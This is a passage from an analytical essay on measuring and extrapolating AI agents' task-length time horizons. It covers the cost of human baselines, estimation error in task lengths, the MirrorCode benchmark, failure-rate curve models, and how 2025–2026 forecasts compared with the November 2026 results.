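| 25% | 12 | $109,000 |
| 10% | 30 | $244,000 |

About half of the attempts at METR's earlier tasks succeeded, and the success rate was often lower on long tasks. A person working for weeks also has more chances to fall ill, lose interest or take another job. But people who give up early cost less. If failed attempts stop halfway, the cost at a 25 percent success rate falls to $75,000.

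If half of the attempts succeed, three baselines for each of 31 such tasks would cost about $2 million. METR spent a little over $150,000 on the original project. The essay *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* says many academics in 2024 were shocked that GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, had cost $100,000. The same amount would now pay for baselines for one or two 100-hour tasks. The essay also describes a much cheaper substitute, asking researchers whether Claude could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. They said no, but such a survey doesn't produce a task length.

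Baselines also cost more as models improve. If the leading model's time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the tasks needed to test it become ten times longer each year. At the same wage and success rate, each baseline costs ten times as much as it did a year earlier.

Recruiting baseliners may be as hard as paying them, because they have to work without AI. In METR's follow-up study of how much AI speeds up software developers, some developers declined to take part, or kept certain work out of the study, because they expected AI to speed that work up. A 100-hour baseline would require someone to work without AI for weeks, and six attempts would produce 600 hours of screen recordings for METR to check for cheating.

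Baselines this long also take time to collect. A professional who can spare ten hours a week needs ten weeks for a 100-hour task. If the leading horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by more than half in those ten weeks.

### Keeping a long task in one piece

A long task must also be hard to divide among several people, so METR excludes searching ten million words of text for a few facts and solving a thousand separate mathematics problems. Most projects that take weeks have some parts that people could divide this way. A task designer has to find work in which later steps depend on earlier ones, then put everything an outsider needs into the instructions.

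Automatic scoring gets harder too. A program can easily check a converted data file, but a month of work usually has many acceptable results, and a test written for one of them may reject the others. One solution is to score the work by a single number that can always improve. In September 2026, METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 on Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model quickly. A program can score this however long the agent works. But the contest has no natural length, since people can keep improving their entries for months. To turn it into a 100-hour task, METR would need to know how well people do after 100 hours, so it would still face the cost of human baselines.

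Agents can also need a lot of computing time. METR limits the tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) and time for each run, and checks afterwards whether the model had enough tokens. On its older suite, about a thousand runs would take a day if nothing broke, though the full process usually takes a week or two. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* describes a single MirrorCode task that cost $2,600 to run, so six runs at that price would cost $15,600.

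Such a run would also not have fit into the evaluation of Opus 5.5, for which METR had ten business days of access and used five tasks. If an evaluator sets a lower time or token limit, an agent may fail a long task because it reaches the limit rather than because it lacks the ability. The measured horizon then depends partly on the limit.

In March 2026 Cotra, who works at METR, doubted that her colleagues could create new software tasks "from a similar distribution" that were long enough to measure the models' true horizons. The new tasks need to be similar as well as long, because if they are easier to divide or more precisely specified than the old ones, a model's measured horizon can jump from hours to weeks without a matching gain in ability.

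### The results of November 2026

Kinniment and colleagues' 20 November update covers public models. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra have reached a horizon of about a working week, and that the leading horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal cites The Information for both figures.

In January, Cotra gave only a 20 percent chance that the time horizon would exceed about 40 hours, or one working week, by the end of 2026. Models reached roughly that level more than a month before the year ended.

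The new horizon agrees well with the older measurements. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had a horizon of 12 hours on the January suite. If horizons double every 3.6 months, going from 12 hours to 40 takes a little over six months, or until around August. A better estimate for Opus 4.6, which accounts for the shape of the curve, is 8 hours. Going from 8 hours to 40 takes about eight and a half months, or until October. Both estimates are plausible, and we can't tell from the November result which was right.

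The November result counts against the upper end of the old interval for Opus 4.6, which was 66 hours. If Opus 4.6 had a 66-hour horizon in February, the leading horizon shrank by November, even though models had clearly improved. This comparison assumes that an hour means the same on both suites. Such a fall could be an artifact if the new tasks are much messier than the old ones or if METR underestimated their lengths. Still, a true horizon of several days for Opus 4.6 now looks unlikely.

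The doubling time doesn't clearly show an acceleration either. It is about 110 days, which is between the January suite's 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. A different starting year could explain a difference of this size.

### Where measured times give way to estimates

Faisal reports that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. The short tasks mostly have measured times, so the scale changes from measured to estimated times as tasks get longer. In the January suite, that change came at around eight hours because METR paid for at most eight hours per baseline.

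A consistent error in METR's time estimates would distort the trend as the leading horizon moves from tasks with measured times to tasks with estimated times. If every estimate were twice as long as it should be, the horizon would gain one false doubling during that move. The error would stop affecting the doubling time once every model in the trend had a horizon well into the estimated tasks.

The size of the distortion depends on where the trend begins. The calculation below uses three older models' horizons on the January suite and assumes that the leading horizon was 40 hours on 20 November 2026. GPT-6 Astra was already out by then, so the resulting doubling times are slightly too long.

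| Starting model | Starting horizon | Doubling time to 40 h | If the 40 h is really 20 h |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 min | 4.7 months | 5.2 months |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 1 h | 3.9 months | 4.8 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5.3 h | 4.1 months | 6.2 months |

Overestimating the length of long tasks by a factor of two adds about half a month to the corrected doubling time when the trend covers more than three years, and about two months when it covers only the last year. The claim that progress has stayed fast since late 2025 therefore depends much more on METR's estimates of task length than the claim that it has been fast since GPT-4 does.

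Kinniment and colleagues include robustness checks, an appendix on difficulty estimation and baselining, and another on time horizon diagnostics. Diagnostic plots like those that Nguyen and Fithian recommend can show whether success keeps falling at the same rate on tasks longer than a day, but only timing people can show whether the estimates become steadily more exaggerated as tasks get longer.

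### The ceiling of the new suite

METR's 16-hour warning still applies to horizons calculated on the January suite, including Claude Mythos Preview's. The November tasks include much longer ones, so the warning doesn't automatically apply to horizons calculated on them.

But the new suite must also have a ceiling, because its longest task is finite. METR placed its warning at about half the length of the longest task in the January suite. If the same proportion holds, measuring a 40-hour horizon reliably requires tasks of at least 75 hours, or nearly two working weeks. An agent with a 40-hour horizon and a slope of 0.8 would still pass a quarter of tasks that take people 160 hours, or a working month. Tasks must therefore already take people several weeks for the strongest public models to fail plenty of them.

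The number of long tasks matters as much as their length. Suppose *n* tasks all have lengths close to the agent's horizon, and the agent either always passes or always fails each one. The standard error of the logarithm of the horizon, using those tasks alone, is

$$\text{SE}(\ln h)=\frac{2}{\beta\sqrt{n}}$$

With a slope of 0.8 and 30 tasks, the standard error of the natural log of the horizon is about 0.46. For an estimate of 40 hours, the 95 percent interval is then 16 to 98 hours. With 100 tasks, it narrows to between 25 and 65 hours. The shorter tasks in METR's full fit can narrow these intervals further.

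If the longest tasks were ten times longer, agents improving at the current pace would reach the ceiling only about a year later. The title of the update by Kinniment and colleagues already describes AI capabilities relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure".

### MirrorCode

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) presents MirrorCode as a way to find the largest software project that AI can complete on its own. METR funded the benchmark and helped develop it, as Rein explains in *MirrorCode* (2026). The two organizations published preliminary results in April 2026 and the full benchmark in June.

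In each task, an agent must rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. The 25 target programs include command-line utilities, programs for analyzing biological data, and interpreters, which run code written in other programming languages. The agent's version passes only if its output exactly matches that of the original, including on tests the agent hasn't seen. Scoring is easy even for very large projects because the original program supplies the correct answers.

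The best-known result is for gotree, a set of tools for working with evolutionary trees. It has about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI believes that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild it. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours, for $251.

The range is wide because it is a judgment rather than a measurement. At 40 hours a week, it runs from 80 to 680 hours. Its midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about 230 hours, and each end is a factor of 2.9 away. Barry found larger errors in METR's own estimates, so even this range may be too narrow. Measuring the time with three baselines would cost $51,000 if gotree takes two weeks and $434,000 if it takes 17, assuming the pay scheme above and a 50 percent success rate.

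One success on a task of this length doesn't mean Opus 4.7 has a horizon of several weeks. An agent with a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6, like Opus 4.6, should pass about 24 percent of 80-hour tasks and 8 percent of 680-hour tasks, so the curve predicts a few successes at these lengths, particularly for a newer model.

The project is probably also easier to divide than METR would like. If the work were spread evenly over 40 commands, each would take a person between 2 and 17 hours. The commands must share some code, but an agent can still finish and check many of them one at a time. The exact specification also helps. Browsers and compilers, other large programs that Cotra says agents have written with some flaws, have unusually clear requirements too. Agents did better on such projects than a naive reading of their measured horizons would suggest.

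Models may also remember the original code, since the target programs are open source. Epoch AI screened the programs for signs of memorization. Models rebuilt several that showed no such signs and failed on some that did, so memory alone can't explain the results, though it could still have helped with parts of a program.

Opus 4.7 scored highest on MirrorCode, at 56 percent, and every model failed the most complex tasks. MirrorCode could therefore still measure stronger models when it came out. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, quotes the developers' estimate that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30 percent and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility.

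If both scores refer to the same tasks, the odds of success roughly tripled in a year. With a slope of 0.8, that is almost two doublings of the horizon, or one every six months. A slope of 0.6 gives one every four and a half months. Both are slower than METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, though an even flatter curve would match it.

The scores are too imprecise for this difference to mean much. Epoch AI's leaderboard uses 15 medium and large programs, each in two programming languages, and runs each of the 30 tasks three times. An agent that can rebuild a program in one language can probably often do so in the other. If it always could, the 30 tasks would provide no more information than 15, and a score near 50 percent would have a margin of error of about 25 points.

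### Are estimated lengths worth the loss of precision?

Random errors in estimated lengths do surprisingly little damage. They flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve makes the horizon less certain. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale with standard deviation *s*, the slope falls to approximately

$$\beta'=\frac{\beta}{\sqrt{1+\pi\beta^2 s^2/8}}$$

Barry puts *s* at 1.05 for an estimate and 0.45 for three successful baselines. If the true slope is 0.8, using estimates instead of baselines widens the interval by about 10 percent. ErnestScribbler found a similar increase, 14 percent, when including the uncertainty in human times on METR's earlier data.

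An evaluator can make up for a 10 percent wider interval with about 20 percent more tasks. Thirty-six tasks with estimated lengths are therefore about as informative as 30 with three baselines each, and those baselines would cost $1.9 million. Barry's figures come from shorter tasks, and estimates for week-long tasks may be less accurate. But even if their errors were twice as large on the logarithmic scale, 60 tasks with estimated lengths would be as informative as 30 with measured lengths.

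An error shared by all the estimates is more serious because adding tasks doesn't reduce it. Researchers might consistently forget how long people spend finding faults in their own work, or miss shortcuts that an expert would take. Since METR has almost no measured times above eight hours, it has little evidence about which error is larger.

A small sample of baselines could limit this error at a much lower cost. If METR picked ten 100-hour tasks at random and got one successful baseline for each, the average ratio of measured to estimated time would be accurate to within a factor of about 2.3, given the usual errors in estimates and single attempts. If half the attempts succeeded, this would cost around $190,000. A factor of 2.3 is still 1.2 doublings, or about four months of progress at the current rate. Forty baselines would reduce the factor to 1.5 and cost $750,000.

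A comparison of METR's time estimates with measured human times would have to include the people who fail. People are more likely to finish tasks that turn out to be shorter than expected, so counting only successes would make the estimates look too long. With failures included, timing people on a random sample of long tasks and estimating the rest would be a much better use of money than collecting three human baselines for every task.

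## How far horizons can be extrapolated beyond the tasks tested

People extrapolate time horizons in two ways. Some extend one model's success curve to tasks longer than any in the suite, for example to estimate how often GPT-6 Astra would complete a three-month project. Others extend the trend in time horizons to models that don't exist yet. Extending the curve requires knowing how an agent's failures build up over a long task, while extending the trend requires knowing how fast AI will improve.

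### A constant failure rate

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple rule for extending the curve, which Zhao describes along with later work on it. Ord suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human time. Its chance of completing a task of length *t* is then

$$S(t)=e^{-\lambda t}=2^{-t/h}$$

Here *λ* is the failure rate, or hazard, and the horizon *h* works like a radioactive half-life. The chance of success is 50 percent at the horizon, 25 percent at twice the horizon and 12.5 percent at three times the horizon.

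If this were right, METR wouldn't need long tasks. An agent that passes 90 percent of one-hour tasks would have a horizon of 6.6 hours, and one that passes 99 percent would have a horizon of 69 hours. The pass rate would have to be measured very accurately, though, because 98 percent would give only 34 hours.

Ord found that a constant rate explained METR's original data well. But it implies an 80 percent horizon about a third as long as the 50 percent one, while METR's 80 percent horizons were four to six times shorter in 2025 and about ten times shorter for Claude Opus 4.6. In January 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted the more flexible Weibull curve,

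$$S(t)=e^{-(t/s)^{\kappa}}$$

where *s* sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if the shape *κ* is 1 and falls over time if *κ* is below 1. Hamilton found values between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. In February Ord dropped the constant rate and concluded that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on.

These curves are fairly close together below the horizon and far apart above it:

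| Human time as a multiple of the horizon | ¼ | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 84% | 50% | 25% | 6% | 0.4% |
| Weibull, *κ* = 0.9 | 82% | 50% | 27% | 9% | 1% |
| Weibull, *κ* = 0.6 | 74% | 50% | 35% | 20% | 9% |
| METR's logistic, slope 0.8 | 75% | 50% | 36% | 25% | 16% |

The choice of curve matters most for agents that pass most of the longest tasks. If an agent passes 80 percent of 16-hour tasks, a constant failure rate gives a horizon of 50 hours. A Weibull curve with a shape of 0.6 gives 106 hours, and a logistic curve with a slope of 0.6 gives 161 hours.

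### Two explanations for one curve

If Ord's revised view is right, an agent that has worked on a project for a day without a fatal mistake is less likely to make one on the second day than it was on the first. But a mixture of tasks with different fixed failure rates can produce the same curve, because the successes on long tasks come mostly from tasks with low failure rates. Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Death rates can similarly seem to level off in old age because the frailest people die first.

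Zhao's proof is easiest to follow for a logistic curve with a slope of 1:

$$S(t)=\frac{1}{1+t/h}$$

In the first mixture, every task has its own constant failure rate *λ*. The rates follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/*h*, so low rates are common and high ones rare. Averaging the chance of success over all tasks gives

$$\int_0^\infty h\,e^{-\lambda h}\,e^{-\lambda t}\,d\lambda=\frac{h}{h+t}=\frac{1}{1+t/h}$$

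In the second mixture, the failure rate rises steadily during every task, so doubling a task's length quadruples its total risk. The chance of success on one task is

$$e^{-Z(t/h)^2}$$

where *Z* is larger for harder tasks. There is a distribution of *Z* for which the average of *e*^(−*Zu*) is 1/(1 + √*u*). Setting *u* to (*t*/*h*)² gives 1/(1 + *t*/*h*) again.

An agent with a constant failure rate can therefore have the same success curve as one whose failure rate keeps rising. Testing an agent on more tasks of every length would not show which kind it is.

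The general result covers tasks whose total risk of failure grows in proportion to *t*^*k*. The failure rate falls over time if *k* is below 1 and rises if *k* is above 1. A logistic curve with slope *β* can come from any *k* equal to or greater than *β*, so a slope above 1 implies a rising failure rate, but a slope below 1 is compatible with a falling, constant or rising one. The slope is above 1 when the 80 percent horizon is more than a quarter of the 50 percent horizon. On METR's original suite, Zhao estimates slopes of 1.07 for o3 and 1.11 for GPT-5, which suggest a rising failure rate, but gives no confidence intervals.

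An agent's chances on very long projects depend heavily on how many tasks have a very low failure rate, which is unknown. An agent with a half-life of 100 hours on one task and 1,000 hours on another would pass 30-hour versions of them 81 and 98 percent of the time, and 300-hour versions 12.5 and 81 percent of the time. A few dozen tasks of up to 30 hours can't show how common each type is. Zhao's argument also assumes the same mix of difficulty at every length, which may not hold for projects that take months.

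### What repeated runs add

Two runs of the same task share its difficulty, so how often both succeed contains information that the success curve lacks. With constant failure rates, passing a task twice is as likely as passing one twice as long, so in the first mixture both runs succeed with probability 1/(1 + 2*t*/*h*). In the second, the probability is 1/(1 + √2 *t*/*h*), which is higher:

| Human time as a multiple of the horizon | ½ | 1 | 2 | 4 |
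|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run succeeds (both mixtures) | 67% | 50% | 33% | 20% |
| Two runs both succeed, constant failure rates | 50% | 33% | 20% | 11% |
| Two runs both succeed, rising failure rates | 59% | 41% | 26% | 15% |

For the median of 20 models on METR's enlarged suite, passing a task twice was about as likely as passing a task 1.6 times as long once. A constant failure rate would give a factor of 2, so the lower figure suggests a rising rate. However, the factor was about 1.7 on tasks with measured human times and almost exactly 2 on tasks with only estimated times, for which Zhao could include just 13 models. The strongest evidence for a rising rate comes from five frontier models on the original suite. None of Zhao's main analyses found statistically clear evidence of a falling rate for any model, so Ord's revised view has little support.

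Even a clear result would not show that agents get worse as they work, because METR's one-hour and ten-hour tasks are different projects, and difficulty for an AI might grow faster than the time humans need. To test for this, researchers could give agents the same task at several lengths, and could also insert errors to see whether the agent recovers.

Whether an agent's failure rate rises or stays constant during a task would affect how people use agents. If total risk grows with the square of a task's length, splitting a project into two independent halves cuts the total risk in half. If the failure rate is constant, splitting the project makes no difference unless someone checks the work in between.

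### Which shape the trend has

Forecasting the horizons of future models requires fitting a curve to past ones. METR compared three trends for models released between early 2019 and March 2025. A linear trend adds the same number of minutes every year, an exponential trend doubles at regular intervals, and a hyperbolic trend accelerates until it reaches infinity on a particular date. The exponential trend fitted much better than the other two.

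METR didn't use an S-shaped trend, which starts out exponential and then levels off, because it has seen no sign of a slowdown. With data from only the early part of the curve, small changes in a few measured horizons would greatly change the estimated maximum.

A good fit to past models doesn't guarantee that the trend will continue. Nguyen and Fithian note that release dates aren't used to calculate horizons, so the exponential growth is only an observation about the models released so far.

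Moss tested four shapes on the enlarged suite, using models up to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. In Moss's statistical model, ability can rise in a straight line (which means exponential growth in the horizon), accelerate along a quadratic curve, follow a power law or level off. All four predicted held-out results almost equally well. These are the dates on which three of them reach a 50 percent horizon of one month and of 125 years, with 95 percent intervals:

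| Shape of the ability trend | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |

The trend that levels off almost never reaches either length. Moss chose 125 years because the AI Futures forecasting group has considered it as a possible threshold for fully automated coding.

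Moss's month appears to be a calendar month of about 730 hours, rather than METR's working month of 167. With a 167-hour month, the straight-line trend would put the horizon below five hours in November 2026, less than Claude Opus 4.5 had reached a year earlier. With a 730-hour month, it gives about 21 hours. The leading models reached roughly 40 hours, which fits the accelerating trends a little better. But the twofold difference between 21 and 40 hours is too small to choose between the straight-line and accelerating trends, especially since METR measured the 40 hours on new tasks whose lengths were mostly estimated.

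A METR employee replied to Moss that models going back to 2019 would favor the straight line or a slightly accelerating power law. Moss then refitted all four shapes with the older models included, and the scores were even closer together. The longer trend also bends at around Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and no single smooth curve fits that bend well. Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a fixed date, but the data didn't constrain the date. These results don't contradict METR's comparison, because six years of data can rule out a sharply curved trend without ruling out a mild acceleration.

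Mild acceleration has little effect over a few doublings and a very large one over many. The next table starts from a horizon of 16 hours and a doubling time of 3.6 months. It shows how many months it takes to reach three longer horizons if the doubling time stays constant, or if each doubling takes 10 percent less or more time than the one before:

| Target, in working time | Constant | 10% less each time | 10% more each time |
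|---|---|---|---|
| One month (167 h) | 12 | 11 | 14 |
| One year (2,000 h) | 25 | 19 | 34 |
| 125 years (250,000 h) | 50 | 28 | 100 |

The predicted date when AI agents reach a month-long horizon depends mainly on the current doubling time, but the date for a 125-year horizon depends mostly on an assumption about acceleration that nobody can yet test.

### Dates for a month-long horizon

With a constant doubling time *D*, the wait until the horizon grows from *h* to a target *H* is

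$$D\,\log_2(H/h)$$

Going from 16 hours to a working month of 167 hours takes 3.4 doublings. That is about 24 months at the original doubling time of seven months, 15 months if the doubling time is 131 days, and 12 months if it is 3.6 months. Starting from April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview with a horizon of at least 16 hours, horizons would reach a working month in April 2028, July 2027 or April 2027, respectively.

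The starting horizon is uncertain too. The interval for Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, one of the wide intervals typical near the top of the suite:

| Starting horizon | Doublings to 167 h | Months at *D* = 7 months | Months at *D* = 131 days | Months at *D* = 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 h | 4.3 | 30 | 18 | 15 |
| 16 h | 3.4 | 24 | 15 | 12 |
| 40 h | 2.1 | 14 | 9 | 7 |
| 55 h | 1.6 | 11 | 7 | 6 |

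The 40-hour row is now the best starting point, because it matches the working-week horizon that Faisal reports for the leading models of November 2026. From there, models would reach a month-long horizon between July 2027 and early 2028. If METR's estimated task lengths are twice as long as they should be, the true starting point is 20 hours, and the month-long horizon would arrive one doubling later, a delay of 3.6 to 7 months.

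METR's original trend implied that the horizon would reach a working month in 2030. Even if growth slowed after November 2026 to the old rate of one doubling every seven months, the horizon would reach that length about two years earlier.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

In March 2025 METR expected time horizons to double one to four times a year, and wrote that if the trend lasted two to four more years, general-purpose agents would be able to do many different week-long tasks. The leading horizon rose from about one hour in February 2025 to about 40 hours, a work week, in November 2026. That is about three doublings a year, within METR's range, and it reached a week slightly before METR's earliest date. However, this horizon is for 50 percent success on mostly software tasks, which is less than the general ability METR had described.

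Cotra's January forecast of a 24-hour time horizon for the end of 2026 is a more precise test. She explains that horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which implied somewhat under 20 hours, and that she went slightly higher because growth might have sped up.

Opus 4.6 came out three weeks later. METR's suite then had 19 software tasks estimated to take more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably. In March, Cotra guessed on her blog Planned Obsolescence that the horizon on this kind of task would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if METR could still measure it.

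The November figure of about 40 hours is between Cotra's two forecasts. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, it would reach a little over 50 hours by 31 December, twice her January median and half her March guess. The March guess may still be right about the strongest models, since METR's update covers only public ones.

Cotra's January forecast was too low because it assumed too long a doubling time, not because the exponential trend broke down. Extrapolating from Opus 4.5's 5.3-hour horizon with METR's doubling time of 131 days gives 36 hours for 20 November 2026, close to the measured 40. METR published that doubling time two weeks after her forecast.

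The March guess probably put too much weight on Opus 4.6. A doubling time of 131 days gives a November horizon of 55 hours when starting from the model's published horizon of 12 hours, but 37 hours when starting from 8 hours, the better estimate given the shape of the fitted curve. METR's fastest doubling time, 89 days, gives 113 hours when starting from 12. A forecaster in March would have done better to treat the jump from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 as partly measurement error and keep the older, slower trend.

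Other forecasts have been wrong too, some too high and some too low. In early 2025, ryan_greenblatt saw fairly good arguments for very rapid progress that year, such as an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes.

Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* estimated that horizons were growing tenfold a year and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. The author expected the gains from reinforcement learning, in which models train by trial and error, to fade once this training took up a large share of computing budgets. In November the doubling time was 3.6 months, which is still tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not yet begun.

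Horizon trends can break suddenly, as one did for models that must answer without writing out their reasoning first. *Think Fast* predicted, from models released up to April 2026, that the horizon for such answers could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts GPT-6 Astra between 8 minutes and an hour, and most likely between 15 and 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra passes nearly all of the tasks, but even its lower end is above the 7 minutes forecast for 2028.

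### What a horizon of months would mean

Even if a forecast of a three-year horizon were accurate, we still wouldn't know what such an agent could do. In METR's note on limitations, published in January 2026, Thomas Kwa points out that all of METR's tasks are self-contained, while most work that takes people months requires collaboration. An AI with a three-year horizon might be able to replace someone on a three-year project if it got the same feedback from a manager, or it might be able to do the whole job without any feedback. METR can't tell which from its results, because none of its tasks require an agent to interact with a person. The trend could also be quite different depending on which kinds of long tasks were added to the suite.

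Cotra doubts that tasks lasting many months exist in the same sense as one-hour tasks. People can divide a month of programming into parts, and they nearly always divide projects that take years. If every large project were a collection of shorter ones, an agent that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to work on projects of any size, with some copies planning and assigning the work and others carrying it out.

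Cotra expects this to work only partly. Dividing a six-month project into parts that can be done without understanding the whole might itself take two months. But agents are cheap and patient enough to keep far more detailed records than human teams do, so the approach could work for a surprisingly large class of software projects.

One of Cotra's colleagues at METR therefore suggested measuring difficulty by how long a large team would need, rather than one person. The two times are nearly the same for METR's tasks up to about 20 hours but could diverge quickly beyond that. Suppose a project takes one person 1,000 hours but a team only 100, because most of the work can be done in parallel. An agent that can handle 100 hours of dependent steps might complete it and get credit for a 1,000-hour task. The measured horizon would then grow faster than exponentially even if the underlying ability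 improved at a steady rate.

Kwa gives another reason to expect faster growth eventually. An AI that could do any task a person can, however long, would have an infinite horizon, and exponential growth never reaches infinity. But the timing is very uncertain. According to Kwa, the AI Futures model has a setting for how difficulty changes from one doubling to the next, and changing that setting alone can move the forecast for the first fully automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

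Kwa still stands by the long-run trend and the forecast for a month-long horizon, which the paper was mainly designed to estimate. The forecast can help with decisions even if the horizon on real projects is much shorter. Naam's 33-fold gap between extrapolated horizons and OpenAI's internal one is about five doublings. If that gap also applied to 50 percent horizons and stayed constant, which Naam disputes, agents would reach a month-long horizon on real work around the start of 2029 at the current rate, or the start of 2031 at the original rate. An organization that needs two years to prepare would have to start almost immediately in the first case, but could wait until early 2029 in the second.
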